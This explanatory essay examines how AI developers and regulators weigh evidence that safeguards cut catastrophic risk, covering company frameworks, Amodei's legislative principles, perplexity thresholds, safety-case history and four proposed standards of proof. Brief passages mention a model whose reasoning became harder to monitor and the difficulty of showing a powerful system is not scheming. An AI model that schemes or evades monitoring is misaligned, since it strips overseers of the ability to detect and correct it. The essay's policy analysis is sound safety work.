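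OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations. New evidence sometimes stops a model, as in 2026, when OpenAI paused training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. At other times the company accepts weaker evidence. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding its reasoning harder to monitor reliably, and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. OpenAI said it would not accept any further loss of monitoring.

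### Anthropic's verbal ratings and outside testing

Anthropic's Risk Reports make a broader claim, about the overall risk from its models, and support it largely in words. They rate risk with phrases such as "low" and "very low", which can hide large changes. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the rating might be "low" both times. A rating could also go from "moderate" to "low" when the risk has hardly changed, if the risk was near the boundary between the two.

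Companies could make phrases like "very unlikely" clearer by publishing the probability range each one stands for. American intelligence agencies do this, and define "very unlikely" as a probability of 5% to 20%. A reader who sees a company use the same phrase about a hidden flaw in its model might assume a much lower probability.

Anthropic revises its ratings, as it did in August 2026, but the ratings are the company's own judgements, so it decides when and how far to revise them.

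Outside testers provide a partial check. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, before release, but only under voluntary agreements with developers. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Anthropic had told the institute that no organization outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The institute can publish its findings but can't block a release.

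### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic now wants governments to make some of these voluntary practices compulsory. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, and answer to an agency that can act on the results. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the agency could block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to aircraft inspection, but aviation regulators already have a numerical limit for catastrophic failures, while an AI agency would have to define "unacceptable".

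Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and outlines five principles for legislation:

- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors
- a pace of development that lets safety work keep up

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the proposed risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, and that state agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model exceeded certain capability limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by their negligence, so a company couldn't defend itself just by showing that its evidence had satisfied the regulator.

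The speed limit would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build the next one. A wait without incidents would provide little evidence of safety. If a model caused one serious incident a year on average, a 90-day period would still pass without one about 78% of the time, and a 60-day period about 85%. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would pass without an incident 96% of the time. A waiting period is more useful if testers spend it trying to make the model misbehave.

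Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report is good enough. He thinks an uncooperative company could probably satisfy any requirement with a worthless document. Embedded evaluators could partly address this because they could see evidence that a company left out. Amodei says they should have "employee-like access", but Mowshowitz reports that companies are giving them less than that, partly to protect trade secrets.

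### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI proposes requiring developers to show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would require reliable monitoring of the model's behavior.

To decide where the thresholds lie, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is:

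(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, if a model gave one correct piece a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4. Its perplexity would be the same if it had split its probability evenly among four options each time, and lower if its predictions had been better.

InfoCom, citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become dangerously capable while its perplexity stayed on the safe side of a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from internal code. OpenAI has not said who would enforce the thresholds.

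Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI, in a separate proposal for international standards, calls for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". These could solve the problem that GovAI found in biological testing, where companies' results are hard to compare. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI says the standards would not automatically lead to licensing or required approval, so governments could agree on what good evidence is without requiring companies to have it before going ahead.

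### What the existing numbers measure

These rules and proposals contain plenty of numbers, but the numbers serve other purposes than measuring how much a safeguard reduces risk:

| Number | Where it appears | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Which harms count as severe |
| More than 10²⁵ calculations in training, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending | Anthropic's June proposal | Which developers the rules would cover |
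| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's principles | How long a developer would wait before using a new model to build another |
| A perplexity score | OpenAI's November proposal | When a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate |

A developer could satisfy every number in the table with a safeguard that halves the risk or one that cuts it a thousandfold. The EU code comes closer to a standard for risk reduction because signatories must estimate the remaining risk and leave a safety margin. However, each company proposes its own risk limit and margin.

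## The arguments for estimates, for observation and for combined standards

A regulator that wanted a firmer rule on calculated reductions in risk could either require that somebody observe the reduction or accept estimates that developers explain properly. It could also combine the two, for example by accepting an estimate for a limited time.

### The case for requiring observed evidence

This argument has three premises:

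1. Outsiders can check an observation more easily than an estimate.
2. Developers benefit from favorable assumptions, and an estimate contains more assumptions to choose from.
3. Factors that nobody can verify make people too confident.

If all three are true, a regulator should credit a safeguard only with the reduction that somebody has observed.

An outsider can repeat a filter test by sending the same attacks and counting how many get through. An outsider checking an estimate has to understand both the system and the calculation. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who helped run the experiment with 27 programs, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) described meeting a European regulator who relied on companies' probabilistic assessments because their systems had become too complex for his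 staff to understand. She asked how the staff could know whether the results were reasonable, and he had no answer. But observations of AI systems aren't always easy to check either. Outsiders can't count incidents without the developer's logs, and METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule.

The second premise doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. In the uplift model, a higher guess about what novices can do unaided turned a threefold cut in uplift into a sevenfold one. Both guesses might be defensible, and a company that wants to release its model has little reason to question the higher one. People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to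 write a safety case free of this bias. Leveson thinks reviewers are just as prone to it. Observed evidence leaves less room for bias, but developers still choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

### The Nimrod safety case

The usual example of false confidence is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

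Haddon-Cave went through the main failings again in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The aircraft's original manufacturers spent four years on its safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. They concluded the aircraft was safe, although they had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that caused the fire. Very few of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods knew the safety case existed. He said military safety cases had led to a culture of "paper safety" and given people a false sense of security.

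Some critics blame the safety case method itself. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had used the method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes his finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with "proper skill, care and attention". In his speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He had recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea.

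The accident only partly supports a rule based on observation. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to see the leaks as normal. Treating those leaks as precursor events would have given a clear warning. But the dangerous design was decades old by 2006, and anyone counting only aircraft lost in this way would have seen no losses for decades.

Accident statistics don't settle whether safety cases work. Leveson (2011) states in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Dangerous industries may be more likely to adopt safety cases, often after an accident. Leveson later called it "dicey at best" to explain countries' accident rates by how they regulate, and comparisons between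 industries have the same problem. Supporters don't have better data. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work on safety cases, but they admit in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the method's value is poor. They reject the complaint that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a real concern.

### What observation would miss

A rule that lets developers claim a reduction in catastrophic harm only after somebody has observed it cannot work until people have died. Its defenders can reasonably count precursor events, laboratory trials and filter tests as observation, but somebody then has to estimate how those measurements relate to the catastrophe, and the rule was supposed to avoid such estimates.

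A rule that credits only observed reductions could also direct money toward whatever is easiest to count. Suppose a developer can afford either a filter that cuts risk by 2 units or better security against theft of the model, which cuts it by 5. The filter produces a daily count of blocked requests, but nobody can observe a prevented theft, so under this rule the developer will buy the filter. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar habit in safety cases called "substitution", in which the author replaces an untestable claim with a related testable one. They object that the resulting argument no longer represents how the harm would come about.

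### The case for estimates

This argument also has three premises:

1. A decision to release a model depends on what will happen afterwards, so somebody has to make a forecast.
2. Other people can challenge assumptions only if the developer states them.
3. A developer that refuses to give a number still makes the same judgement, but nobody else can see it.

The third premise is the least obvious. Suppose a company's board would not release a model if it thought the chance of a disaster was 1 in 1,000 per year. If the board approves the release, it has judged the chance to be lower, even if nobody wrote down a figure. If there is a written figure, critics can ask where it came from and later compare it with events. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers help a company find the step in a scenario where a safeguard would do the most good.

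They also warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise. In the worked example, safeguards cut uplift to 0.0405 successful attacks a year. The arithmetic is exact, but the inputs would be mostly guesses, and estimates from the teams that assessed the ammonia plant differed by factors of up to 14,000. A developer could reduce the problem by publishing a range such as 0.004 to 0.4, but it would have less control over newspapers and customers, who may repeat "threefold" without the assumptions behind it.

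Stating the assumptions is also of little use unless somebody has the time and skill to challenge them. Leveson noted that Norway had about 100 specialists to oversee 105 offshore installations, while the US had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. AI regulators could manage with a small staff because there are far fewer leading AI developers than oil platforms, but many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that build them.

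The arguments for observation and for estimates don't refute each other. There are good reasons not to trust a developer's estimate, but somebody still has to make an estimate.

### Risk models inside safety cases

A safety case can use both kinds of evidence by including a risk model alongside test results. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company arguing that it has identified, estimated and reduced all the main hazards. A risk model can support the claim that the company identified and estimated the hazards, and test results can support the claim that it reduced them. They want the risk modeling to be thorough in its own right because a safety case can cause what Leveson calls "argumentative closure", in which people find an argument convincing and stop looking for failures it leaves out.

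In one framework they suggest, regulators would require developers to model risk, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. This would let outsiders challenge the assumptions. But it requires estimates reliable enough to compare with a limit, and SaferAI advised in its own cyber report against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

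Feakins and colleagues focus more on how developers have adapted safety cases. AI researchers justify using them by pointing to industries such as nuclear power, but the justification works only if AI developers also adopt the techniques those industries use. One such technique is a log of every hazard and what the company did about it. For a threefold cut in uplift, the log would show whether the company had considered removing dangerous material from its training data before it relied on filters. The argument's weak point is its premise that safety cases succeeded in other industries. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one that called the evidence for their value poor.

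Hawkins proposes that people writing a safety case stop after adding each level of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. Independent reviewers would later examine the whole case. He also separates the argument that a risk is low from the argument that the evidence for it is trustworthy. A developer would then have to explain why its red team is as good as real attackers, instead of leaving that assumption inside a calculation. Hawkins illustrates the method on a simplified insulin pump, so it's hard to say how well it would work for a frontier model.

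Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will be able to write convincing safety cases for the most powerful systems. To show that such a system has very little chance of causing human extinction, a company would have to protect it from theft by the most capable governments and establish that it isn't scheming. If companies build these systems within a few years, they probably won't be able to do either. Competition also makes a company unlikely to stop just because it can't write the safety case. On this view, the most useful tests are those that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safeguards work best.

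Feakins and colleagues respond to the related criticism that developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases. They say that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their response doesn't address the point about competition. A regulator with the power to stop a release could address it, because a company that failed to write a convincing safety case would have to wait.

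### Four combined standards

The modeled threefold cut in uplift shows how combined standards would work. In that example, an assistant without safeguards adds 0.1215 successful attacks a year, and the model predicts that safeguards reduce this to 0.0405. The developer has measured only that the safeguards double the time its testers need. (As before, the numbers are illustrative.)

| Standard | Rule | Uplift the regulator counts, in successes a year |
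|---|---|---|
| Matching | A claim can be no stronger than the evidence for it | No figure, only the measured delay |
| Discounting by half | Half of an unverified reduction counts | 0.081 |
| Asymmetric crediting | Estimated harms count in full, and reductions count only when somebody has observed them | 0.1215 |
| Provisional approval | The estimate counts until a fixed date | 0.0405, then 0.1215 unless new evidence supports the estimate |

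### Matching the claim to the evidence

Under a matching standard, the developer could say that its safeguards doubled the time skilled testers needed. It could add that uplift would fall threefold if the model's assumptions were true, but it couldn't simply say that the safeguards cut risk threefold.

To say more, the developer would have to measure whether delay makes novices less likely to succeed. It could give some novices a protected assistant and others an unprotected one, and set both groups the same difficult but harmless task. If the true success rates were 25% with the protected assistant and 40% with the unprotected one, the trial would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would measure success only on the harmless task, so the developer would still need some reason to think that a dangerous task is similar.

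This standard keeps developers honest, but a regulator would still need an estimate to decide whether doubling the attackers' time makes the model safe enough. A developer could also word its safety case carefully and still make the "threefold" claim in its press release, so the rule would have to cover all the company's public statements, as the FDA's rules do for tobacco.

### Discounting unverified reductions

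A discount needs a precise definition. Let R₀ be the uplift without safeguards, R₁ the modeled uplift with them, and d the share of the reduction that the regulator accepts. The uplift that counts is:

R = R₀ − d × (R₀ − R₁)

With d at one half, the developer in the example could claim a cut from 0.1215 to 0.081, a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. Under this formula, the factor can never exceed 1 / (1 − d), so a developer that claimed a thousandfold cut would get credit for slightly less than a twofold one. If the regulator halved the factor itself, the thousandfold claim would become 500-fold and the discount would hardly matter.

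The developer can get credit for a larger share by testing the model. If the trial with novices showed 80% of the predicted effect, the regulator might raise d to 0.8, which would raise the credited factor to about 2.1. Before a trial like this, the size of the discount would be arbitrary.

A fixed discount is also unfair to developers who make careful estimates, because others can exaggerate theirs to offset it. If the developer assumed that safeguards quadruple the time needed, the model would predict no uplift. Crediting half of that reduction would give a credited factor of 2, which is more than the developer would get from an honest estimate.

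### Counting harms in full and reductions only when observed

Asymmetric crediting is the strictest of the four. The developer would have to say that its assistant may add 0.1215 successful attacks a year, but it could not claim that its safeguards reduce risk until somebody observed a reduction. There are two good reasons to treat harms and reductions differently. Developers choose which reductions to look for, so their errors are likely to be in their own favor. And if a developer overestimates a reduction, other people suffer the harm.

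For rare catastrophes, however, the rule would almost never give a safeguard any credit, so developers would have less reason to pay for one. Without safeguards, the example has 0.162 successful attacks a year, including those by novices who didn't need the assistant. It would take about 18.5 years without a successful attack to show that the safeguards had any effect. Even if they worked exactly as modeled, the chance of going that long without one would be only about 22%.

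The rule suits indirect effects better, since developers can rarely show that the benefits exist. It could also work for fraud and other common harms, where a developer can measure a reduction within months. But developers would have a reason not to look for harms, since a harm that nobody has estimated doesn't count, so outsiders would have to make those estimates. The regulator would also have to define "observed" strictly, or developers would present block rates as observed reductions in risk.

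### Approval that lapses

Under provisional approval, the developer could claim the full threefold reduction in risk, but only as an estimate and only until a fixed date. Before release, it would agree with the regulator on what to measure and what results would count as failure. In the example, it might have to run the trial with novices, keep a red team working on the live system, and stage incidents to find out how many its monitors catch. If the results were late or disappointing, approval would end without the regulator having to prove anything. Approval has to end automatically because drug companies with accelerated approval can keep selling while their trials run late.

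People are exposed to the risk during provisional release. A year of it adds 0.0405 expected successes if the estimate is right and 0.1215 if the safeguards do nothing. Strigini (2025) suggests using a looser limit like the second figure as a backup, provided there is high confidence that it holds even if the main claim is wrong. If the regulator were 80% confident in the threefold cut and sure of the backup, a year would add about 0.057 expected successes (0.8 × 0.0405 + 0.2 × 0.1215). The regulator could then decide whether a year at that level was acceptable, or allow fewer users at first.

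The standard works only if the developer can withdraw the model. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that define it), other people have copies, and ending approval changes little. Companies that replace their models every few months could also restart the approval period with each version, so approval should cover the safeguard and its successors together. The regulator also has to be willing to enforce the end date. After customers have built their businesses on a model, they will press for an extension, and the FDA's renewal for IQOS shows how a regulator can grant one without the planned studies.

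Provisional approval is the most promising of the four for catastrophic misuse if the regulator can tolerate the backup figure for as long as the approval lasts. If it can't, the developer should have to produce better evidence before release.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

When evidence is weak, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI could have cut their chances of success to a fifth or nearly tripled them. That range is too wide to prove either that AI helps novices or that it doesn't double their chances. The company could therefore release its model if critics had to prove that AI helps, but would have to wait if it had to rule out a doubling itself.

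Many companies still work as if critics had to prove that an AI is unsafe. According to *Safety Cases Explained*, these companies test for a few dangers before release but could release the AI whatever the results. The tests are meant to answer "did we find problems?", while a safety case is meant to answer whether the company can show that the AI is safe. Buhl and colleagues think that as systems become more capable, it becomes more important for developers to explain why those systems are safe enough.

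Developers should bear the burden of proof for catastrophic risks because they have the data, can run the experiments, profit from the release and can delay it. The people who might die in an attack can do none of this. The main objection is that nobody can prove that a disaster won't happen, so a burden of proof could become a ban, and it would favor companies in countries that don't impose it. A regulator can avoid the first problem by saying in advance what evidence would be enough. The second is a serious drawback, and probably only an agreement between countries would remove it.

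The developer's burden of proof should be lighter when harm is common and recoverable, because the developer can release the model, count the harm and correct its mistakes. Critics should have some burden too, or anyone could block a model by imagining a disaster. A standard could require critics to describe a plausible route to harm, and then require the developer to show that the route is closed or unlikely.

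Somebody independent also has to judge the answer. Squair (2014), an engineer who replied to Leveson in the mailing-list discussion, compared a safety case to a scientific hypothesis, which people should challenge with independent methods and evidence before they accept it. He wanted "pitiless non-advocate reviews" to be routine. The developer should pay for these reviews as part of its burden of proof, but the regulator should choose the reviewers, since a company that picks its own can choose lenient ones.
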